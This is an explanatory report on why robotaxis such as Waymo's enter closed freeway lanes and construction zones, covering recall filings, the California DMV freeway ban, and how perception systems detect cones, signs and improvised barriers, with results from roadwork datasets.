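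In a traffic break, police cars slow or hold back everything behind them, usually so that someone can deal with a hazard ahead. The police cars close the road, so no cones or signs are needed. Rivers writes that the Waymo car briefly moved onto the shoulder to overtake, until police blocked the shoulder too. Waymo's June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may never have applied on an ordinary stretch of I-280.

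It is not entirely clear whether a group of three cars entered a closure once or twice. The DMV describes three cars entering on November 5, while Waymo's filing describes three entering on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the filing as stating that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Two separate incidents therefore seem more likely than a wrong date, with the November 5 cars among the eight that Waymo had already counted. If so, the November 6 update failed within three days.

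On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, an order that applied to both its deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The agency noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections following similar incidents in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Press accounts of the order mention no numerical threshold for that evidence.

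Waymo suspended all commercial freeway rides on the same day, affecting the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continued.

On November 19 the company filed the closed-lane recall together with a separate one on hand signals from police and other emergency staff. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, including both the fifth-generation system and the newer sixth. The recall report describes the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, though Wilkins attributes those words to the DMV. So recognition and response were both still at fault five months after a remedy that had targeted them.

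As of November 30, Rivers reported, Waymo had no final fix and was dealing with the defect by keeping its cars off freeways.

The June remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rate per mile may have fallen considerably, because the fleet had grown in the meantime and freeway service had reached Austin, but confirming this would require the mileage.

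Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after the company said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Apparently ordinary closures

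Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the devices were improvised, faded or knocked over. Waymo refers to ramp closure signs in Phoenix and lane-closure cones in the Bay Area, and its November filing again refers to cones. The case is therefore evidence of trouble with closures that seem ordinary as described. A system that misses a proper ramp closure sign would probably do no better with a hand-lettered one, but the filings contain no evidence on that question.

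The closures may not have fully met the standard either. Waymo did not have to describe the condition of the devices, and a taper with several cones missing would still count as cones marking a lane closure. Inspectors' records from Maryland suggest that small defects like this are common.

A good deal of the information that would settle the matter remains undisclosed:

- the position, spacing and condition of the signs and cones, and whether a working arrow board stood at the start of the taper
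- how fast the cars were going, how far they drove inside the closures and how close they came to workers
- which hazards the Bay Area cars were avoiding
- whether remote staff noticed any of the entries as they happened, and what they did

Waymo presumably has camera and lidar recordings of most of these incidents. Until it or a regulator publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether a vehicle entered a closed area because the closure was poorly set up or because the software mishandled a good one. Road agencies also have an interest in the answer, because they are partly responsible for fixing poor closures.

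### Cars stuck behind cones on a ramp

Two years earlier, in April 2024, Waymo cars had trouble at a closure for a different reason. One evening, a Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot came to a closed road near a Highway 101 on-ramp. Its only other route was the freeway. At that time Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver, so the car had no permitted route. It pulled over in an area blocked off by cones, and other vehicles followed it in. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that six of its cars ended up stuck (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*).

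A Waymo spokesperson called the coned-off area "a safe location, out of the traffic lane". Stopping there was arguably reasonable for a single car with nowhere to go. But some of those who followed it were human drivers, who perhaps took the first car's movement as a sign that the way was open. A witness on Reddit described people getting out to move cones and a construction sign so that traffic could pass. Waymo's roadside team cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

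The closure removed the car's last permitted route, so it could have got stuck even if it had understood every cone. Recognition may therefore have played little part. An ordinary detour can leave a car stuck if the alternative route lies outside its operational design domain.

### Chains and gates

Some closures have no traffic control device, only a chain across a driveway or a gate across a private road. Waymo's cars hit such barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024.

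When NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024, it had reports of 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, with no injuries. Some incidents involved gates, chains or parked cars, and in others Waymo's vehicles appeared to disobey traffic control devices. The agency soon asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo later reported nine more.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, broadly the same division as in the freeway filings. A thin chain is hard to detect because it covers few pixels in a camera image and reflects few lidar pulses, whereas a closed gate is large and solid. Detection was probably the main problem with chains, and response probably mattered more with gates, but Waymo gave no breakdown.

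Waymo released a software update as the remedy on November 7, 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo said the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but again gave no figure. The company did not formally recall 1,212 systems until May 2025, when every car already had the new software. It described the recall as a way to meet its reporting obligations.

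When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2025, it had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury. Investigators also learned that the cars seemed to have problems entering construction zones and responding to traffic control devices, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency therefore had signs of this weakness before Waymo started its freeway service.

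### Wet concrete, a hidden officer and a late warning

Other companies have had similar failures. In August 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into a paving site on a San Francisco street and got stuck in wet concrete. The city's public works department said that cones marked off the site and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block. If so, the car did not stop for either the cones or the workers. Fresh concrete is flat and grey, much like a road, so the surface itself probably showed few signs of a hazard once the car had passed the cones.

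People directing traffic pose a further difficulty because they move and can be hidden from view. Waymo's hand-signal recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo's system apparently did not retain the instruction to wait as a human driver normally would if, for example, a bus passed between them and the officer. The company finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

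The worst outcome involved driver assistance, not an automated driving system. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing its three occupants. Road works had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the other side. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its assistance system on when the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and started to slow the car. The driver took control one second later. The car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

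At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second, so the driver had at most about 100 metres to understand the diversion, brake and steer. Xiaomi also said automatic emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to objects such as cones and water-filled barriers.

The case differs legally and practically from Waymo's, because a driver who uses an assistance system must keep watching the road, while a robotaxi has no driver to warn or to take over at the last second. Still, the crash shows how little time remains when a system reacts to the barrier at the end of a closure instead of the signs and cones before it.

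### Why the crash record doesn't give the rate of missed closures

Waymo's overall safety record looks good. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also found, from federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

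This record does not rule out a serious weakness at closures. Waymo's two freeway filings list 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, but none ended in a collision, so none count in the crash statistics. Most of the miles behind those statistics must also come from city streets, because freeway rides began only in November 2025.

Twenty-four entries without a collision are too few to show that entering a closure is safe. If each entry had carried an independent 12% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.88^24 ≈ 0.047), so the data cannot rule out a risk of around one in eight per entry. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because entries into the same closure on the same night are hardly independent. The people at risk include workers on foot.

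The recall filings count missed closures, but they don't give a rate either, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered in total, including those they handled correctly. If the cars encountered 1,000 freeway closures during the 38 days in the spring, 13 entries would be a miss rate of 1.3%, but if they encountered 100,000, it would be 0.013%. The first rate would be alarming, while the second might compare well with human drivers, for whom the filings give no figure.

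The count of 13 is probably incomplete, too. Waymo wrote that its committee restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events", but didn't describe the others. A car that fails to recognise a closure may not log anything unusual. The company would then learn of the error only if a passenger or road worker reported it, or if a later review of the recordings found it.

False closures, where a car wrongly treats an open street as closed, are even harder to find in public data. California's immobilisation reports cover only cars that need rescuing. A car that turns round and takes a longer route causes no crash and prompts no recall, and the passenger may never know why the trip took longer.

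## How does an automated vehicle detect and classify a cone, barricade or sign?

In its recall filings, Waymo attributed several missed closures to a failure to recognise them. Recognition takes several steps and produces a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. If the software loses a cone at any step, the planner behaves much as it would if the sensors had never detected it.

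### One cone, from sensor to object list

A cone on a freeway ahead of an automated vehicle appears in each camera frame as a small patch of orange pixels. A detector draws a box around the patch and gives the box a class, such as "traffic cone", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector is usually a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects.

The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, such as orange litter, but also more real cones. The choice matters more for cones than for cars, because detectors tend to give small objects low scores. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The number of boxes nearly doubled.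 Average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding all objects with few false alarms, rose by 5.2 points for cones and 1.0 for cars.

A camera measures direction well but is poor at measuring distance. An 18-inch cone 86 metres away fills as many pixels as a 28-inch cone at 134 metres, so the pixels alone don't reveal which cone it is. Lidar can distinguish them because each reflected pulse gives a point with a measured position. Deniz and Koçyiğit tested the effect of measured distance by keeping the same camera detections and changing only the source of the distances. Average precision over ten classes was 18.3 with distances estimated from the images and 29.8 with lidar.

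Lidar also works in the dark, but it records no colour, returns fewer points from distant objects, and highly reflective surfaces can distort its readings. Waymo (2026) says one improvement in its newest lidar is that it avoids distortion near highly reflective signs, so earlier versions presumably had this problem.

Radar copes best with rain and snow and measures speed directly, but it is less useful for detecting cones. Even 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, produces much sparser and noisier data than lidar, according to *Horizon3D* (2026). Cones are also stationary. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that radar can detect stationary objects, but the software often ignores them to avoid braking unnecessarily for overhead structures. Cones and drums are mostly plastic or rubber, which reflect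 radio waves far more weakly than a car body does, so radar is more likely to detect a truck parked behind the cones than the cones themselves.

The next step, fusion, combines data from the sensors. *Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025) describes a simple version for cones in a driving simulator. The software groups nearby lidar points into clusters, works out where each cluster would appear in the camera image, and matches it to a camera box. It takes the cone's colour from the camera and its position mainly from the lidar.

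More elaborate designs differ in when they combine camera and lidar data, which can determine whether they detect a distant cone. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, 2026) reviews several. One early-fusion method attaches the camera's class scores to individual lidar points, which helps only if the object has some lidar points. One late-fusion method uses camera detections to rescore objects proposed by a lidar-based detector, so it cannot recover any that the detector missed. Both methods can miss a cone that is clearly visible in the image because too few lidar points fall on it.

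One remedy is to let the camera propose objects too. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at the self-driving company Waabi, collects proposals from both sensors, removes duplicates and checks each remaining proposal against the data from both. On highway recordings with objects up to 230 metres ahead, it scored 88.9 AP for cones, compared with 82.6 for lidar alone and at most 83.0 for two methods that used the camera only to filter or rescore lidar detections. It is too slow to run in a moving vehicle, so its developers suggest using it to label training data.

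A tracker then links detections from successive frames, so that the software treats them as one cone rather than several. Tracking removes false detections that appear in a single frame and fills gaps when a passing car hides the cone. It can also lose real objects. As a vehicle approaches something at the roadside, the object's image grows slowly at first and then very fast, and a tracker designed for steady motion fails to link the detections. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm measured this for road signs in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026). On deliberately difficult scenes, their detector found 73% of the signs present, a measure known as recall. Two standard trackers reduced recall to 68% and 69%, and a tracker designed for the accelerating motion raised it to 74%.

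Finally, the software converts the cone's position relative to the vehicle into a position on the road, normally by comparing it with a stored map of the lanes. The finished entry might record a stationary traffic cone, with a confidence of 0.83, 60 metres ahead and 20 centimetres inside the right-hand lane. It does not record whether the lane is closed, because working that out from a group of devices is a separate task.

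### How much of the cone is visible in time to stop?

At 65 mph a vehicle covers 29 metres every second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at a firm but not violent 4 m/s², its stopping distance is

29 × 1 + 29² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 134 metres.

The shortest cone that the US manual allows on a freeway is 28 inches (0.71 metres) tall. A camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees has a focal length of 960 ÷ tan 30° ≈ 1,663 pixels, so a cone 134 metres away appears 1,663 × 0.71 ÷ 134 ≈ 9 pixels tall. A lidar with 128 beams spread evenly over 40 degrees has a beam about every 0.31 degrees. At that distance, neighbouring beams are 0.73 metres apart, so about one beam hits the cone, and sometimes none does.

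The answer depends heavily on speed and braking:

| Case | Stopping distance | Cone height in image | Average lidar beams on cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 134 m | 9 pixels | 1.0 |
| Two seconds to react | 163 m | 7 pixels | 0.8 |
| Braking at 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 239 m | 5 pixels | 0.5 |
| Braking at 8 m/s², an emergency stop on a dry road | 82 m | 14 pixels | 1.6 |
| 35 mph instead of 65 | 46 m | 26 pixels | 2.8 |

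Spotting individual cones is therefore much easier in city driving than in freeway driving. The one-second reaction time also has to cover everything from capturing the image to applying the brakes, including any wait for more frames to confirm the cone.

The choice of sensors matters about as much. Waymo says its newest cameras have 17 megapixels. If one of them produced a 4:3 image covering 60 degrees, the cone would be about 22 pixels tall instead of 9. But Waymo doesn't give the angle, and the car has only 13 cameras (Waymo, 2024), so some may cover more than 60 degrees and show the cone smaller. Waymo also says its sensors cover the surroundings up to 500 metres away, but this isn't the distance at which they can identify a cone.

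Lidar beams need not be evenly spaced over a wide angle either. In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) used a 128-beam lidar with a vertical resolution of 0.1 degrees as a reference instrument. About three of its beams would hit the cone at 134 metres. Its horizontal resolution is 0.2 degrees, which is 47 centimetres at that distance and wider than a typical cone, so some of those three beams could still miss the cone to one side.

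To save computing time, many detectors shrink the image before they search it, which can discard detail the camera captured. Wullrich and colleagues reduced their images to 640 pixels wide, which would leave the cone in this example only 3 pixels tall. Some systems avoid this by searching a full-resolution crop of the road ahead.

The calculation assumes harsher conditions than most real closures, because a vehicle approaching a lane closure usually has to merge rather than stop, and a standard freeway closure starts with signs almost a mile before the drums. But it is about right for a crash scene where a fire crew has just put out its first few cones. With so few pixels, the detector may have very little information for recognising a cone that has lost its colour or fallen on its side.

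### Reading a sign

Unlike a cone, which means roughly the same thing wherever it stands, a sign can mean different things depending on what is on its face. The software therefore has to find the sign, classify its shape and symbol, and read any words.

Even finding a sign is hard at long range. Lazar and colleagues note that a sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. They first tried to locate signs directly in three dimensions, but beyond 100 metres only a handful of lidar points landed on each one. If the lidar and camera were misaligned by a fraction of a degree, or out of sync by a few milliseconds, those points no longer lined up with the sign in the image.

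They switched to finding signs in the image and using lidar as supporting evidence. Retroreflective sheeting sends laser pulses straight back, as it does headlamp light, so a sign in good condition gives an unusually bright return. The finished system missed 0.49% of signs in a test on more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries.

Another network then classifies each sign as readable, unreadable or facing the other way. Blur, severe weathering or a partial obstruction can make a sign unreadable. Readable signs go on to the stages that identify the symbol and recognise the text. Finally, the system decides whether the sign is relevant. A relevant sign must be within 100 metres, on or near the drivable part of the road, and facing the vehicle. Its message must also apply to the vehicle's path, so a speed limit for another lane doesn't count.

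These filters keep a lot of clutter from reaching the planner, but some could also remove off-standard signs. The system uses lidar brightness to correct its estimate of which way a sign faces, and it treats a dim return as the back of a sign. A sheet of plywood with DETOUR painted on it has no reflective sheeting, and neither does a sign whose sheeting has worn away. The system could therefore mistake either for the back of a sign and discard it, even if the lettering was clear in the camera image. Lazar and colleagues don't report a test of this.

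The 100-metre limit also leaves little room to stop for a closure. A vehicle at freeway speed covers that distance in a little over three seconds, which Lazar and colleagues consider enough time to respond to something like a new speed limit. If the closure were right behind a ROAD CLOSED sign, a vehicle doing 65 mph would need to brake at about 6 m/s², much harder than in the calculation above.

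A camera has to be closer to a sign to read its words than to recognise its shape. The Federal Highway Administration requires letters at least 8 inches (0.20 metres) tall on the remote-controlled STOP/SLOW signs that some road crews use instead of a flagger's paddle. In the example camera's image, these letters are 2 or 3 pixels tall at 134 metres. If the text recogniser needs about 10 pixels, a reasonable working assumption, it can't read them until the vehicle is 34 metres away, or just over a second at 65 mph. The camera can distinguish the red octagon and the orange diamond from much further away, so the software can often act on a standard sign without reading it. A hand-lettered board has no standard shape, so the software has to rely on the words.

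### A chair, and a plank on trestles

Improvised devices include a kitchen chair placed over a pothole and a bare plank laid across two trestles. How a system handles them depends a good deal on how its designers have defined "object".

Most detectors have a fixed list of classes. The usual nuScenes list has ten, including "traffic cone" and "barrier" but not "chair". Deniz and Koçyiğit stress that such a detector cannot report an eleventh class at all. It may ignore a chair in the road or label it as something on the list. A plank is more likely to get a useful label because it resembles a barricade, and "barrier" would be right for practical purposes. Adding chairs to the list requires labelled pictures of chairs in roads and another round of training, and the detector would still have no class for other improvised objects, such as shopping trolleys.

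An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects described in words, so an engineer can add "chair" without retraining it. These models learn from captioned images, and the one in Waabi's system was trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. However, someone still has to name each object to look for. Deniz and Koçyiğit used 13 prompts, and because the model searches the image separately for each one, checking for everything that people might put in a road would be slow. The wording matters too. When they used "person", the model also marked people on advertising billboards, so they had to change the prompt to "pedestrian".

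The model can misclassify even ordinary devices. Of the cones within 30 metres in the same tests, it detected 85.8% but labelled only 72.1% as cones. The most common wrong label was "barrier", which may be harmless because both objects can mark a closed lane. The tests covered only the ten standard classes, so they don't show how often the model would detect a chair. Even a correct label would be of limited use to the planner, because it wouldn't indicate why the chair is there.

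Some systems use an occupancy model, which detects objects without needing to classify them. The model divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied. Its main advantage, according to *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026), is that it can represent the shape of any physical structure, whether or not it belongs to a known class. The model marks the cells filled by a chair or a plank as occupied, and the planner keeps the vehicle out of them.

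This can prevent a collision even if the vehicle doesn't recognise the closure. If the plank blocks the only lane, the vehicle correctly stops, but only because it has no room to pass. If the plank covers half of a wide lane, the vehicle may steer through the gap and into the trench that the plank was guarding. Steering round the chair is probably what the resident wanted. The cells look much the same in all these cases, so a system that relies on them alone will respond correctly to some closures only by chance.

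Occupancy models also depend on object classes more in practice than in principle. According to *LOC* (2025), developers typically train them on a closed set of categories, so they handle unknown ones poorly. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a model specifically to pick out unfamiliar objects in the grid. It scored 65.5% on a measure where random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. Lidar can also miss thin objects. With the evenly spaced lidar from the freeway example, a plank 20 centimetres deep can sit entirely between two beams at any distance beyond about 37 metres.

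A developer can, and probably should, combine all three designs. Occupancy is a good safeguard against collisions, a fixed list is fast and accurate for common devices, and an open-vocabulary model can name some of the rest.

### A roadwork detector in Berlin

Early systems relied mostly on signs. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Recognition of Highway Workzones for Reliable Autonomous Driving*, used signs in video recordings to locate the start and end of highway work zones. They identified every boundary correctly in their tests, but the method depends on signs being present. Shi and Rajkumar (2021), in *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared cameras, lidar and a combination of the two, and found that the combination balanced the accuracy of lidar with the longer range of cameras. Ahammed, Hossain and Obermaisser (2024), in *A Computer Vision Approach for Autonomous Cars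 to Drive Safe*, reported a score above 94% for cones, beacons and barriers, but all their training and validation images came from a simulator.

The system Wullrich and colleagues built at the Freie Universität Berlin is a useful example because they tested it on real streets and reported its failures in some detail. It has four fixed classes: barriers, cones, and two kinds of striped vertical panel, one for passing on the left and one for passing on the right.

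The training data came from the United States and Germany, but most of the cones were in the American images. The team first took an American collection of roadwork images, removed what didn't suit German practice and relabelled the rest, which left about 4,200 images. Cones made up 68% of the labelled objects, partly because the collection's makers had used a cone detector to choose many of the images. The team then continued the training with 2,000 images from its own drives in Berlin. These contained more than 10,500 objects but only 89 cones, because German crews mostly reserve cones for short-lived incidents.

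At first the network raised too many false alarms. The researchers ran it on about 20 hours of recorded driving, checked roughly 100,000 frames in which it had reported something, and found more than 3,200 with false alarms. They added these frames to the training data as examples of scenes with no roadwork objects, until such images made up over 60% of the total. False alarms fell by more than 80%, and the network also missed fewer real objects.

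The system accepts a bounding box from the camera only if it matches an outline from the lidar. The car's six low-resolution lidar units outline obstacles of any kind. They might well outline a chair, but a chair would fit none of the network's four classes, so the system should not record it as roadwork.

At 50 km/h, the system must also detect an object five times before treating it as part of a roadwork site. It needs only three detections at 80 km/h and two at 100 km/h, because a faster car passes the object in fewer frames. At ten frames a second, five detections take about half a second, or 7 metres of travel at 50 km/h. The rule is sensible, but it protects least against false alarms at high speeds, where sudden braking is most dangerous.

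The system tracks objects only within 50 metres. On the earlier assumptions about reaction and braking, a car could stop in that distance from about 59 km/h (37 mph), which is fast enough for many city streets but far too slow for a freeway. The team's immediate aim was to map roadworks rather than to brake for them, and the system mapped them well. At eleven Berlin sites, the measured corner points were on average 32 centimetres from their true positions.

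Overall scores for the four classes, which combine precision and recall, were near 90%. Precision, the share of detections that were real, was about 99% or higher for every class, but recall, the share of real objects detected, was 76% for barriers and 75% for "pass left" panels. The researchers favoured precision by setting high confidence thresholds, because a false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily. With almost no threshold, recall for those two classes had been around 90%. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the researchers expect the system to detect them as the car gets closer. The network found all the relevant objects at the eleven sites, which is reassuring for mapping but less so for a vehicle that needs to react early.

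The cone results look the best, with perfect precision and 95% recall, but they deserve the least trust because the test set had only ten cones. Wullrich and colleagues trained six versions of the network on different portions of the data. Five versions found all ten cones, and the other missed three that stood behind a mesh fence. The researchers call this a rare scenario, but fences are common around building sites.

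The sensors are a more basic limitation. The network can detect a cone in the camera image, but the system needs a lidar outline to locate the cone on the road, and the lidar units register something so small only when the car is very close. Wullrich and colleagues say that only better sensors will solve this.

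## How well does recognition hold up on worn, unfamiliar or foreign devices?

Wullrich and colleagues tested their Berlin detector on devices similar to those it was trained on. A vehicle in service also encounters panels from other states, signs covered in mud and sometimes chairs. Researchers measure performance on less familiar objects with public datasets of labelled recordings, but until recently these contained few road works. nuScenes, for example, has only 19 sequences that pass through a work zone.

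### Road works in 18 American cities

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents 7,416 images of road works from 18 US cities. The Carnegie Mellon University team took about a third of them around Pittsburgh with a phone and selected the rest from published road-inspection videos. They sorted the objects into 15 classes, including cones, drums, vertical panels, workers and police vehicles, and noted which way each arrow board pointed. They also transcribed more than 8,000 temporary signs and found 360 different texts and 62 kinds of graphic.

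Without further training, the open-vocabulary detectors OpenSeeD and Detic scored APs of 2.9 and 4.2. Mask R-CNN, a conventional detector, scored 29.9 after training on the new images. Both open-vocabulary detectors build on 400 million captioned images, but those captions probably contain very little about road works. The two models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may well do better.

Even the higher score probably overstates performance on off-standard devices, because the team chose its images by hand from video frames that Detic and a cone detector had flagged. A site with a few ordinary cones had a good chance of getting into the dataset, but the software was unlikely to flag a site marked only with a branch.

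### What an AP of 30 says about a moving vehicle

In ROADWork, AP is the average of a detector's scores at ten thresholds, from 50% to 95%, for how much a detected outline must overlap the true one to count as correct. An AP of 30 therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses 70% of the cones. At the 50% threshold alone, the same detector scored 48.3.

The stricter thresholds are very hard to meet for small objects. The freeway cone in the earlier stopping-distance calculation was about 9 pixels tall at 134 metres, and would be about 5 pixels wide. If the cone is treated as a rectangle and the detector places it one pixel too high and one pixel too far left, the true and detected rectangles share 32 of the 58 pixels they cover together. That is an overlap of 55%, so the detection fails eight of the ten thresholds. On the road, the error is about 8 centimetres in each direction, too small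 to affect the driving.

AP also weights every class equally, so poor results on rare arrow boards lower the score as much as poor results on cones.

AP also treats each image separately, whereas a vehicle sees the same drum in many frames. If a detector had an independent 50% chance of finding a drum in each frame, it would find it at least once in ten frames 99.9% of the time. A detector that always found one of two equally common drum designs and never found the other would also find half of all drums in single frames, but ten frames would be no better than one. Both detectors would get the same AP, although a vehicle relying on the second would drive into some closures every time.

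AP also doesn't show how far away the objects were. The best substitute is the breakdown by size. The trained detector scored 43.8 on large objects and 16.0 on small ones, which by the usual convention cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. The distant freeway cone is well below that limit, so 16 is a better guide than 30 to how well the detector would perform at that range.

Nearly all the images in ROADWork are of daytime scenes in good weather, so they can't show how well a detector recognises a drum at night when its reflective sheeting is gone.

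### Moving to the next city

Although all 18 cities are in one country with one national manual, their devices differ enough in appearance to affect recognition. Barriers, vertical panels and tubular markers vary from city to city, as do police cars. When Ghosh and colleagues added training images one city at a time and tested on all the cities, the score rose by 7.4 points.

They also trained a detector on labelled images from one city, then tried recent methods for adapting it to the other cities with unlabelled images. It still performed worse than a detector trained on labelled images from every city. At the 50% overlap threshold, the gap was 5.4 points for cones, 12.6 for drums, 13.8 for barricades and 20.7 for vertical panels.

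The order makes sense, because cones look much the same everywhere, while panels are rarer and vary more. It suggests that a robotaxi that recognises cones well in Phoenix may not recognise vertical panels well in Boston. A company can collect and label images in each new city before launching there, as Wullrich and colleagues did when they adapted American training data to Berlin. This helps with designs that are common locally, but less with a device that one contractor uses twice a year.

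### A German motorway by day and night

*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) provides the night-time data that ROADWork lacks. The researchers drove a car with six cameras and a 128-beam lidar through 6 to 7 km of road works on a German motorway, where one carriageway was closed and all traffic used the other. They recorded 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night, about a week apart. Human experts marked 227,399 objects in three dimensions. About 69,000 of these are roadwork equipment, all in one class, "barrier".

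The team compared three detectors, each trained and tested separately on the day and night recordings. The table gives their AP:

| Sensors (detector) | Barriers, day | Barriers, night | All classes, day | All classes, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 86 | 92 | 76 | 78 |
| Cameras only (PETR) | 39 | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Both (BEVFusion) | 80 | 90 | 75 | 78 |

These scores can't be compared with ROADWork's, because here a detection counts if its centre is close enough to the object's true position. The last two columns can't be compared with each other either, because the night test leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which were too rare.

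Lidar did well in the dark, as expected, while the cameras' score on barriers fell by 9 points. Adding cameras to lidar didn't improve detection. Xie and colleagues suggest that the lidar already gave enough information about large, solid objects and that the camera images mainly added noise.

The lidar scores would probably be lower for a few cones on an open freeway. The labelled barriers in the daytime recordings returned an average of 89 lidar points each, but about one beam hit the distant cone in the earlier calculation. The test also ignored anything more than 54 metres ahead or to the side, while the recording car would have needed 62 metres to stop from its typical daytime speed of 67 km/h, on the earlier assumptions about reaction and braking. The training and test recordings come from the same few kilometres of road, so the detectors had already learned from very similar equipment.

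None of the recordings separates darkness from rain. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes a simulated dataset that does, combining day, dusk and night each with no rain, medium rain and heavy rain. The dataset's nine object types are ordinary equipment such as cones, barrels, fences and concrete barriers.

### What simulated road works added

A single German site cannot show how devices differ abroad, so Xie and colleagues also built road works in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used six layouts, such as a lane closure and a lane shift, and more than 100 models of signs, cones, barriers and other objects. A setting switches the equipment between six regional standards, which differ more in their signs and lane markings than in their cones:

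| Region | Roadwork warning sign | Temporary lane markings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orange diamond, black border | White or yellow |
| Australia | Yellow diamond, black border | Yellow or white |
| China | Yellow triangle, black border | Yellow or orange |
| Finland, Sweden, Iceland | Yellow triangle, red border | Yellow |
| Germany, Austria, Switzerland | White triangle, red border | Yellow |
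| Most other European countries | Yellow triangle, red border | Yellow or orange |

Differences in markings may be more dangerous. At German road works, yellow lines override the permanent white ones, while in the United States a yellow line normally separates traffic going in opposite directions. A system could therefore detect yellow lines perfectly in both countries but misinterpret them in one.

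To test how much the simulated data helped, the team trained the three detectors on different data mixtures and tested them all on the real motorway. In the next table, "Ordinary driving" means DrivIng, a dataset the same group had recorded with similar sensors. Each cell gives the AP over all classes, first by day and then by night.

| Training data | Lidar only | Cameras only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
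| Simulator | 13 / 25 | 1 / 0 | 14 / 19 |
| Ordinary driving | 45 / 45 | 11 / 7 | 8 / 24 |
| Motorway road works | 76 / 78 | 37 / 33 | 75 / 78 |
| Road works and ordinary driving | 78 / 83 | 37 / 40 | 79 / 82 |
| All three | 79 / 86 | 41 / 44 | 83 / 88 |

Simulated data was nearly useless alone, but adding it to real data helped a little. The gain was 1 to 6 points, and was larger for detectors that used cameras. The combined detector was already slightly ahead of the lidar-only one by day, and the added data put it ahead at night too. However, these averages include cars and trucks, with no separate figures for barriers, so it is unclear how much detection of roadwork equipment improved.

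In a second, more specific experiment, the team trained detectors on simulated images, real images from ROADWork or both, and tested them on ROADWork's real images of American road works. Mask R-CNN scored 4.1 with simulated images only, 30.2 with real images and 35.6 with both. The newer Mask DINO scored 5.7, 38.0 and 43.2. The best trained detectors now score well above the original 30.

Mask R-CNN's 5-point gain is hard to reconcile with its more detailed scores, though. It gained only 1.4 points at the 50% overlap threshold and 2.0 at the 75% threshold, so its gains at the other eight thresholds would have to average more than 6. Its scores rose by 2.5 points for small objects and 1.0 for medium ones, but fell by 3.2 for large ones. The team attributes that fall to work vehicles, which are often large and which the simulator lacks. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to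 assume a gain of a few points, mostly on smaller objects.

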